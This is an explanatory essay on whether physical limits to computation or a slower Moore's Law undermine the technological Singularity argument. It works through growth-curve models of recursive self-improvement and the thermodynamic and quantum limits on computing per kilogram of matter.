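# Do physical limits on computation, or a slower Moore's Law, defeat the Singularity argument?

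## The Singularity argument and its link to Moore's Law

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period of runaway growth in machine intelligence. People who expect it argue that machines will eventually match human intelligence and then help design their own successors, making progress faster than ever before. Much of the argument's popular appeal comes from the computer industry's record. For about half a century, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors (the switches that do the computing) on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's Law. This raises the question of whether the Singularity could still happen if chips stopped improving, either because they reached physical limits or because engineers ran out of ways to shrink transistors.

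Whether physical limits or a slower Moore's Law defeat the Singularity argument depends on the version of the argument. Three versions have shaped the debate, and they rely on computing power to very different degrees.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest version of the Singularity argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

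That chain of reasoning does not require chips to keep getting faster. In his abstract, Good identified a better understanding of the human brain or human thought as what was missing, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory. The argument's weak point is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine might well design a slightly better successor without the improvements ever adding up to much, for instance if each step is harder than the last. Steady exponential growth is not an explosion either. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but does not make anyone suddenly rich.

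Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, extended Good's runaway argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that human forecasting fails once something smarter than people drives progress, and called this a point where "our models must be discarded". He traced the word "singularity" to a remark by John von Neumann in the 1950s, though he thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

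Vinge did rely on hardware, mainly for his dates. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: artificial intelligence, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that the first three depend in large part on better hardware. He based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

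Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to come at all. At a workshop in 1992, some participants estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case, Vinge reckoned, the gap might be as wide as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap takes ten doublings, or 20 years, to close, and the larger one takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years. If the larger gap was real, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity. Hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and the world would be left with very powerful computers that never "wake up". So one of the founders of the argument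 accepted that a hardware stall could accompany its failure. In his scenario, the stall comes before machines are good enough to take over the design work.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the version of the Singularity argument that depends most on computing trends. He argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and at greater length in 2005, that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He called this the "law of accelerating returns". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his estimate that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000" years of progress than 100. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

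*Singularity draft review* (2005), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, identified Moore's Law as the key to the case for machine intelligence in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). That is fair, but Kurzweil treated the integrated circuit as only the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and when one flattens another takes over. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth paradigm. His theory therefore predicts the end of Moore's Law, but it relies on four past transitions between paradigms, which do not guarantee another.

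Later retellings blur these differences. An archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*, begins its account of Good's scenario with computers increasing in power, a premise missing from Good's own summary. Readers who meet the argument in that form will overestimate how much a chip slowdown damages it.

### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits". His claim was about the "complexity for minimum component costs", meaning the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Putting more components on a chip spreads the fixed cost of making and packaging it, so each component gets cheaper. Past a certain number, though, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore noticed that the cheapest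 number had been doubling every year, and he extrapolated from about 60 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975, which is ten doublings.

In "Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics" (1975), Moore revised his forecast and expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years. This became the usual form of Moore's Law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles at that rate at little extra cost.

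People often credit Moore with predictions he did not make. He did not predict that chips would get cheaper, as a participant in the discussion at Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) pointed out, so the price of the cheapest computer need not approach zero. Nor did he predict that chips would get faster. In a popular version of the law, speed and capacity double every 18 months, and CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* uses this version to get 33 doublings in fifty years, roughly a ten-billion-fold gain. Doubling every two years gives 25 doublings over the same period, a gain of about 34 million-fold. The results differ by a factor of about 300, so it matters which version a writer uses.

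Moore's Law is an industry trend, not a law of nature. Moore drew it from a handful of data points and changed the rate ten years later. It lasted because chipmakers, toolmakers and their customers each invested in the next generation of chips, expecting the others to do the same. This works as long as engineers find ways to shrink the parts and somebody pays for the factories. Moore never thought the trend would last forever, and in The Next Web's *What is the Technological Singularity?* (2011) he gives it another 10 or 20 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has since called it "over after a solid fifty year run" in *The End of Moore's Law*. How much it has slowed depends on what one measures.

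### Units, and two sorts of limit

A transistor count is a poor guide to how much computing a machine does. The usual unit for that is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Writers often confuse the amount with the rate. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so confusing the two here produces an error of a factor of 86,400.

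The word "limit" causes worse confusion because it can refer to either an engineering limit or a fundamental one. An engineering limit applies only to a particular technology. For example, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a mask, and New Humanist's *why you might not want the most powerful computer imaginable* explains that this light determines how small the components can be. Light with a shorter wavelength allows smaller components. A fundamental limit follows from the laws of physics and applies to every technology. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit.

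Moore called the size of atoms "a fundamental barrier". Strictly, it is an engineering limit, though one that is very hard to overcome, because it applies to switches that engineers carve out of solid material. It also limits only the size of the switch, so computers can still get bigger, and Moore went on to say that the industry would just make bigger chips.

### The dispute in its common form

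Critics often claim both that exponential growth always ends and that Moore's Law is already faltering. The AI textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig have observed that improvement in a technology tends to follow an S-curve and level off. Jeff Hawkins, the computer designer and brain theorist, has applied this idea to self-improving machines, arguing that computers can only get so big and so fast, so such a machine would reach the same end point as ordinary progress, a bit sooner. Gordon Moore was also sceptical about the Singularity.

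Defenders reply that the physical limits are a long way off. Kurzweil's chapter of answers to critics has a section headed "Exponential Trends Don't Last Forever", followed by one headed "A Virtually Unlimited Limit". Defenders argue that a kilogram of matter could perform vastly more computation than it does in any existing chip, which leaves room for enormous change before the limits matter. They also say that the slowdown in Moore's Law only postpones the Singularity.

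Both sides can be right about their facts because they are mostly discussing different limits. The slowdown of Moore's Law is evidence about engineering, while the claim that there is room for more computation per kilogram is about fundamental physics. Neither refutes the other, and each side draws stronger conclusions from its point than the point supports.

Defenders of the Singularity argument can point to the distance between today's computers and the physical limits, but that distance does not mean computers will keep improving. Light travels more than a million times faster than a Boeing 747, yet airliners have not become appreciably faster since the 747 entered service. The defenders' claim that a slower Moore's Law would only postpone the Singularity holds if growth continues at a lower but lasting rate, but it may fail if the rate keeps falling.

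The critics' inference is no safer. Physical limits defeat the Singularity argument only if they would stop machines from becoming powerful enough to transform the world, and the existence of limits does not show that they are that low. Physical limits do rule out a literal infinity, but the arguments of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil do not require one.

### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the Singularity had begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," a remark that Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a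 co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar claim in a speech at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. Clark (2026) published the speech in *Import AI 477* and wrote that it was "evident we're in the early stages of the singularity".

None of them means quite what the older writers meant. Altman describes a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal, which Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. Clark describes a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, and the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, which allow better AI. People remain part of this loop. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he expects human scientists to supervise "hundreds or thousands" of AI experts each. In Good's explosion,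 by contrast, the machines do the designing. Axios noted in August that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Vinge's version, in which the future becomes unpredictable, hardly fits a period for which Anthropic's economists are modelling American GDP.

These speakers also run or co-founded companies that sell the technology, a conflict of interest that Clark himself raises. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that any single moment will ever deserve to be called the Singularity, and is sure that none will this decade.

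The 2026 claims depend little on Moore's Law. The economist Anton Korinek, in slides on the Bank of England's website, estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI models grows more than fourfold a year, while Moore's Law gives a factor of about 1.4. Over two years, that is at least sixteenfold growth rather than twofold, and denser chips cannot account for the difference. Developers have bought many more chips, run them for longer and used designs better suited to the work. Korinek estimates that software also becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), a column in The Business Times, cites a November estimate by the research firm METR that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier, and that extra training compute could not explain the change. This is a secondhand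 report about one company's models. If it is correct, it is evidence for something closer to Good's mechanism than to Kurzweil's curve.

### What a judge of the dispute has to settle

The questions below are in working order, since the answer to each one sets the terms for the next.

1. What growth curve does the argument need, and what does a ceiling do to it?
2. How much computing do the laws of physics allow in a kilogram of matter?
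3. How far below that are today's chips? If the gap is small, the critics have won and the remaining questions hardly matter.
4. How much intelligence does extra computing power buy? A trillionfold gain in FLOP/s is worth little if each further factor of ten adds almost nothing.
5. How much has Moore's Law slowed, and on which measure: transistors per chip, speed per dollar or operations per joule of energy?
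6. Does a slowdown of that size delay the Singularity or prevent it?
7. Can software go on improving if chips do not?
8. Could AI itself speed up chip design, or the building of factories and power stations, enough to make up for what the industry has lost?

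## Writing the argument as a growth curve and adding a ceiling

A claim about runaway growth is hard to test until someone writes it as an equation. That means choosing which quantity is growing and how its growth depends on the amount already there. The quantity might be the speed of a processor, the computing power a dollar buys, or some measure of intelligence. The second choice matters more, and critics and defenders often make it without noticing. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, and no date on its curve stands out from the others, yet *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), a critical essay, describes the Singularity as exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion.

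### Three growth curves

The growing quantity is x, its starting value is x₀, and the time in years is t. The constant k sets the pace of growth.

In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size: dx/dt = kx. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), and every doubling takes the same time, 0.693/k years. A processor whose speed doubles every two years has k = 0.35.

In hyperbolic growth, a larger x also raises the percentage rate of growth. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², whose solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). As t approaches 1/(kx₀), the denominator approaches zero and x passes every finite value. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The hyperbolic curve is the only one of the three with a singularity in the mathematical sense.

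Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling L. The equation is dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), and the solution is x = L/(1 + (L/x₀ − 1)e^(−kt)). While x is far below L, the factor (1 − x/L) is close to 1 and has little effect. Growth in absolute terms is fastest when x is half of L, and after that point x never doubles again.

Putting the same bracket into the hyperbolic equation gives dx/dt = kx²(1 − x/L). If L is far above the starting level, this curve still rises very steeply before it levels off at L, so a physical limit does not by itself rule out the explosive growth that people call a Singularity.

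### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The speed-doubling argument combines familiar assumptions to get a hyperbolic growth curve. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the whole Singularity argument, Chalmers (2010) credits the speed-doubling argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996.

Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AI systems of human ability, running on those computers, take over the engineers' work. After two years the speed doubles, so the AI systems think twice as fast and finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds four years however many doublings there are. After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ of the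 four years remain.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time left before the four years are up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes |

All these points lie on the hyperbola x = 4/(4 − t). The four-year figure depends on the AI systems moving to faster machines only when each new generation is finished. If they gained speed continuously, x would become infinite after 2.9 years.

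With a ceiling at 20 doublings, about a millionfold, growth stops two minutes before the four years are up. Speed no longer becomes infinite, but in the last six months before the ceiling it still rises from 8 times its starting value to about a million times. An objection to the infinity alone therefore does not refute the explosion. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that his Singularity does not reach infinite levels of computation or of anything else measurable, and he gave a finite limit for the whole universe.

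With a ceiling at three doublings, speed reaches eight times its starting value after three and a half years and stays there. Ordinary progress, with a doubling every two years, would take six years to get there. This is the situation Jeff Hawkins had in mind when he said that self-improving machines would only get to the same end point a bit sooner. For a ceiling of n doublings, ordinary progress takes 2n years and self-improving progress takes just under four. The feedback saves two and a half years if the ceiling is at three doublings, and 36 years if it is at twenty. Hawkins's conclusion that there would be no Singularity holds only if the ceiling is low, so it does not follow just from the fact that computers have limits.

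### When part of the work cannot be hurried

The weak step in the speed-doubling argument is the assumption that faster thinking shortens the whole cycle. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) pointed this out to Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. He wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power would double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the AI systems experience them.

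Designing a chip involves building, testing and waiting for equipment as well as thinking, and faster thinking does not shorten the waiting. Suppose each generation takes at least three months of calendar time. The first four doublings then take 3.75 years, as before, and every later one takes three months, so twenty doublings take 7.75 years. Even without a ceiling, the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, because after the fourth doubling it is an ordinary exponential that rises sixteenfold a year.

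It may be more realistic to suppose that half of the original two-year cycle is thinking, which takes half as long after each doubling, and half is physical work that always takes a year. The intervals are then 2 years, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, never falling below one. Twenty doublings take 22 years, against 40 at the ordinary pace, so progress is less than twice as fast even without any limit on computers. The length of the physical steps depends on factories and equipment, and a critic of the speed explosion would often do better to argue about the length of the cycle than about the laws of physics.

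Yudkowsky gave up the 1996 version. Chalmers notes that the original web article is labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the argument from hardware trends. On his website, Yudkowsky also calls everything he produced up to 2002 obsolete. He returned to the weak step in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998. He said he could not answer, though he thought it would be "way off base" to expect chips to improve only as much per year as they had in 1998. If that is right, the speed of the engineers' computers affects the pace of chip design much less than the four-year argument assumes.

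### Solomonoff's version

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked with a more careful model eleven years earlier. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending on machines runs at a constant rate R, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, in one year at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. His two equations are

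dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first means that the community grows as fast as money can buy new members. The second means that computers improve at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers working on them. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and the c² term makes the curve hyperbolic.

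With R = 0.1, which he took to mean ten million dollars a year, Solomonoff found that c reaches infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending it takes 4.6 years, and with a tenth it takes 21.5. Solving his equation exactly gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, slightly less than he printed. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore changes the time by less than a factor of five.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he most doubted the assumption that the cost of computing would fall forever. He claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

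Adding a ceiling on computing power per dollar shows how much that more modest claim depends on hardware. In Solomonoff's model, x rises about 8,700-fold by the time the community reaches a hundred times its original size (c = 100). If x can rise only a thousandfold, c reaches 100 after 11.3 years instead of 10.9. The delay is only about five months because spending continues to add machines even after they stop getting cheaper. If x can rise only eightfold, c is at about 3 when x stops rising, and at the same spending it needs another 120 years or so to reach 100. The model also assumes that machines never wear out, so the true delay would be longer in both cases.

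### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The models so far are about computing power. Chalmers wrote the argument in terms of intelligence, and he did not count a mind as more intelligent merely because it runs faster. His argument has three premises.

1. There will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
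3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also made every premise conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to build such systems, or active efforts to prevent them.

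He offered two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise rests on the idea that whatever method produces AI will probably be "extendible", or easy to improve. That is likely for a learning algorithm, but he conceded that it is much less obvious for brain simulation, because a better simulation would only reproduce the same brain more accurately.

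The third premise, Good's intelligence explosion, depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers also considered how the thesis might fail, with a 10% gain leading to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would compound to a final level just 21% above the start. This is also a ceiling, but it comes entirely from the difficulty of designing intelligent systems and would exist even if matter could compute without limit.

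Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the Singularity. He still thought the thesis had some plausibility, since small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it compares two people at one moment in history, so it gives little evidence about whether the work would be harder for the fortieth generation of machines than for the first.

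He was less worried about physical limits. He accepted that physics bounds both speed and intelligence, and that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource. But he saw little reason to think human brains are anywhere near the bound, because it would be surprising if evolution had reached it so recently. He also needed the proportionality thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, not forever. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 commentaries, he defined the event as a rapid increase to superintelligence, a definition that does not involve infinity.

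To use physics against Chalmers, a critic has to show that the limit lies below superintelligence. Hawkins's claim does not do this, even if the ceiling on speed is low. In an example from Chalmers, each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, and needs two subjective years of design work. If speed is capped at eight times the starting value, each later generation takes three months, and the hundredfold gain in intelligence arrives after 15 years. If the cap is a millionfold, the gain arrives within about half an hour of speed reaching it. Fifteen years is slow by Yudkowsky's standards but well inside the decades that Chalmers allowed. The example assumes that the later gains come from better designs and need no extra computing power, which anyone who thinks intelligence depends mainly on hardware should reject.

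### Felten's two objections

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten raised a different difficulty in his posts for CITP. He argued that a literal singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and he thought virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. He also correctly noted that even faster-than-exponential growth need not become infinite. For example, the function e^(t²) eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every time t.

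His historical claim is doubtful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment under the post that the human population once grew by about 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, and then 1%. At those rates, the doubling time fell from roughly 69,000 years to 69. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could reach 10% or 100% a year before they stop rising, since most people would count that as a singularity.

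The economist John Quiggin reached a similar view in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on his website about Kurzweil's book. He wrote that a few years of economic growth at 70% a year would make most current economic calculations irrelevant, whether or not it amounted to Kurzweil's Singularity. Five years at that rate would make an economy 14 times as large, compared with 16% larger after five years at the usual 3%.

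Felten's second post, for Princeton CITP, is a stronger objection because it challenges the proportionality thesis. He suggested that the ability to design machines might grow only with the logarithm of intelligence, so that each tenfold gain in intelligence adds the same amount to the pace of improvement. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so there is no explosion even though his equation contains no ceiling. Felten found such diminishing returns "very plausible" based on his work in complexity theory and the record of computer chess, but he did not claim to know that machine design works this way. His argument undermines Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it does not show that one would not.

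### S-curves and the distance to the top

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves and had himself published on accelerating change, wrote *The Singularity Myth* (2006) in response to Kurzweil's book. His central objection is that Kurzweil mistook a logistic curve for an exponential one. He argues that growth in the real world levels off, and that the steep part of an S-curve looks exponential until it starts to bend.

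Modis also objected to the "knee" that Kurzweil saw in the curve, the point at which slow growth supposedly turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, and where the knee seems to be depends on where the plot ends. If a quantity doubles every two years, a 20-year plot seems to take off near the end, reaching half its final height in year 18. On a 40-year plot, the curve still looks flat at year 18 and seems to take off around year 38. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a factor of ten, the curve is a straight line. A hyperbola does become infinite at a particular date, and a logistic curve does have a turning point, but a writer who claims either has to show that the data follow that curve.

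Kevin Kenny, another commenter under Felten's first post, remarked that it is nearly impossible to predict the turning point of a logistic curve until one has almost reached it. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every two years at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. After 13 years it has reached about 83, while a pure exponential would have reached about 91. The logistic curve is only about three months behind, and few industries keep records accurate enough for anyone to notice the difference. Less than seven years later, the quantity has reached half of its ceiling and will never double again. With a ceiling of a million, the first 13 years would have looked almost the same.

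So past growth is very weak evidence of how far away the ceiling is. The ceiling could be close even after decades of steady doubling, and only an independent calculation of the limit can determine the distance.

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection with his succession of paradigms, in which each new technology starts a new curve. Placed end to end, those S-curves can add up to something close to an exponential. He opened his epilogue with Gordon Moore's 2004 remark, "No exponential is forever . . . but we can delay 'forever.'"

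The reply works as long as the next technology arrives on time. Suppose each technology provides ten doublings over 20 years and then stops improving. If its successor is ready at once, the doubling time stays at two years, but a ten-year wait would raise the average to three. Eugene Leitl (1996), also replying to Yudkowsky's claims on the Extropians list, expected this kind of uneven progress. He thought computing had already entered a "saturation zone", and he predicted a jump when massively parallel machines became mainstream, followed by a wait for nanotechnology once chip printing reached its limits.

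Whether the chain continues is a question about history as much as engineering. Solomonoff, who credited past progress to the same run of new technologies, admitted that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. That seems right for the chain of S-curves, since both sides know the same four transitions and draw opposite lessons from them. Laplace's rough rule for runs of successes puts the chance of a fifth transition at five in six, and the chance of five more in a row at one in two. The rule treats inventions like draws from an urn, so the numbers deserve little trust, but they show how quickly confidence should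 fall as the chain gets longer.

A chain of S-curves also has a ceiling. New technologies can get past an engineering limit, but each one brings computing closer to the fundamental physical limit. If physics allowed another 50 doublings, five more technologies that each provided ten doublings, as in the example, would use them all up.

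## Calculating the physical limits for a kilogram of matter

The usual way to estimate the distance to the physical limit is to calculate how much computing the laws of physics allow one kilogram of matter to do. The answer depends on what one counts, because physics sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off when it erases information, and maximums on how many times a second it can change state and how many bits it can hold. Larger machines also have delays, because signals take time to cross them, and overheat, because heat can leave only through the surface.

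### Heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A machine that draws one watt can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

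The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never let two different states merge into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the information about its earlier value has to go somewhere else. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that it goes into the microscopic motion of molecules, which is heat. A NOT operation, which swaps 0 and 1, need not release any heat, because the input can always be worked out from the output. An AND operation takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different inputs, so a chip that keeps only the output has lost information and must give off heat.

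John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that every logical operation has a minimum energy cost. According to Reilly and Lloyd's *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), Landauer showed that only irreversible operations have one. An experiment described in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) supports him. Researchers moved electric charge across a resistor without erasing any known information, and the process released much less heat than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. The limit therefore does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasure.

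Even a reversible computer has to erase bits to correct its errors. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that if each operation has a small probability ε of going wrong, the computer must erase about ε log(1/ε) bits per operation. With one error in ten billion operations, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹ bits per operation, which is tiny but still matters at very high speeds.

The minimum heat per bit is proportional to temperature, but refrigerating the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed. Even with an ideal refrigerator, pumping the heat out to warmer surroundings takes at least as much energy as the colder computer saves. The limit therefore depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. In deep space, at about 2.7 kelvins, it is about 110 times lower than in a warm room.

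### How well the experiments support Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit went untested for half a century because the heat involved is so small. In the first test, in 2012, the memory was a microscopic bead in a liquid, held by a laser in a trap with two wells, one for 0 and one for 1. The experimenters erased the bit by tilting the trap so that the bead ended up in the chosen well wherever it had started. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that they tilted the trap by moving the small chamber that held the bead. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports that the average heat settles at Landauer's limit when the erasure is slow. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) confirmed the limit with a bead in a "virtual" trap, where a feedback system imitates the two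 wells.

Computers do not erase bits slowly, so the cost of fast erasure matters more here. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny vibrating cantilever as a one-bit memory. Slow erasures came within 1% of Landauer's limit. For erasures of duration τ that were slow compared with the time the cantilever takes to settle, the work was close to

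W = kT(ln 2 + B/τ),

where B was about 4.2 periods of the cantilever's vibration. The cantilever vibrates 1,090 times a second, so an erasure lasting ten periods, or about nine milliseconds, costs 1.1 kT, which is 60% above Landauer's limit. The formula fails for still faster erasures because the memory has no time to pass its heat to the air. It warms up, and the minimum becomes kT instead of kT ln 2, plus the extra cost of moving quickly.

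The figure of nine milliseconds applies only to this device. A much smaller memory can settle much faster, so the cantilever's B doesn't give the energy needed to erase a bit in a chip. But in theory, too, faster erasure takes more energy. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, calculated the minimum work for very fast erasure when an engineer can adjust only the tilt and barrier of the memory. Halving the time doubles the work. If the erasure has to succeed almost every time, this restricted control requires about twice as much work as complete control over the memory's shape. There may also be a shortest possible time for erasing a bit. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, found signs that it is ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided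 by 2π. At room temperature that is about 25 femtoseconds (25 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes one apparent exception, an experiment in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 on average. The two wells differed in size, and erasure takes less energy when the bit ends up in the larger one. Landauer's figure of kT ln 2 applies to a bit with two equivalent states.

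### Operations per second

The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs at least a time

t = h/4E

to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it started in. Here h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

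A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from the original when the oscillations are so far out of step that their overlap with the original cancels. A system with little energy has only slow oscillations, so this takes longer.

The proof starts from the overlap at time t, which is the sum of pₙe^(−ixₙ), where pₙ is the fraction of the state with energy Eₙ and xₙ = 2πEₙt/h. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging this inequality over the energies, weighted by pₙ, and setting the real and imaginary parts of the overlap to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which proves the theorem.

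Physicists already had a similar limit that depended on the spread of the system's energy, ΔE, instead of its average. That limit alone allowed a system with low average energy but a huge spread to change arbitrarily fast, which Margolus and Levitin ruled out. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) combined the two limits into one in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*.

A system with one joule of energy can change state at most 4/h, or about 6 × 10³³, times per second if it flips back and forth between two states. If it passes through a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that, about 3 × 10³³. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each one runs proportionally slower.

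The machine contains this energy and can reuse it, whereas the energy in Landauer's limit leaves the machine as heat. The two limits restrict different things, so neither is a correction to the other.

Hans Bremermann estimated the older speed limit in 1962. Its usual form is the total energy of a mass, mc², divided by Planck's constant, which gives 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second per kilogram. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, calls Bremermann's calculation "back of the envelope" and treats the Margolus-Levitin theorem as its refinement. The theorem gives twice Bremermann's figure for long sequences and four times for simple flips. A factor of four hardly matters for numbers this large, but a writer should still say which version a figure comes from.

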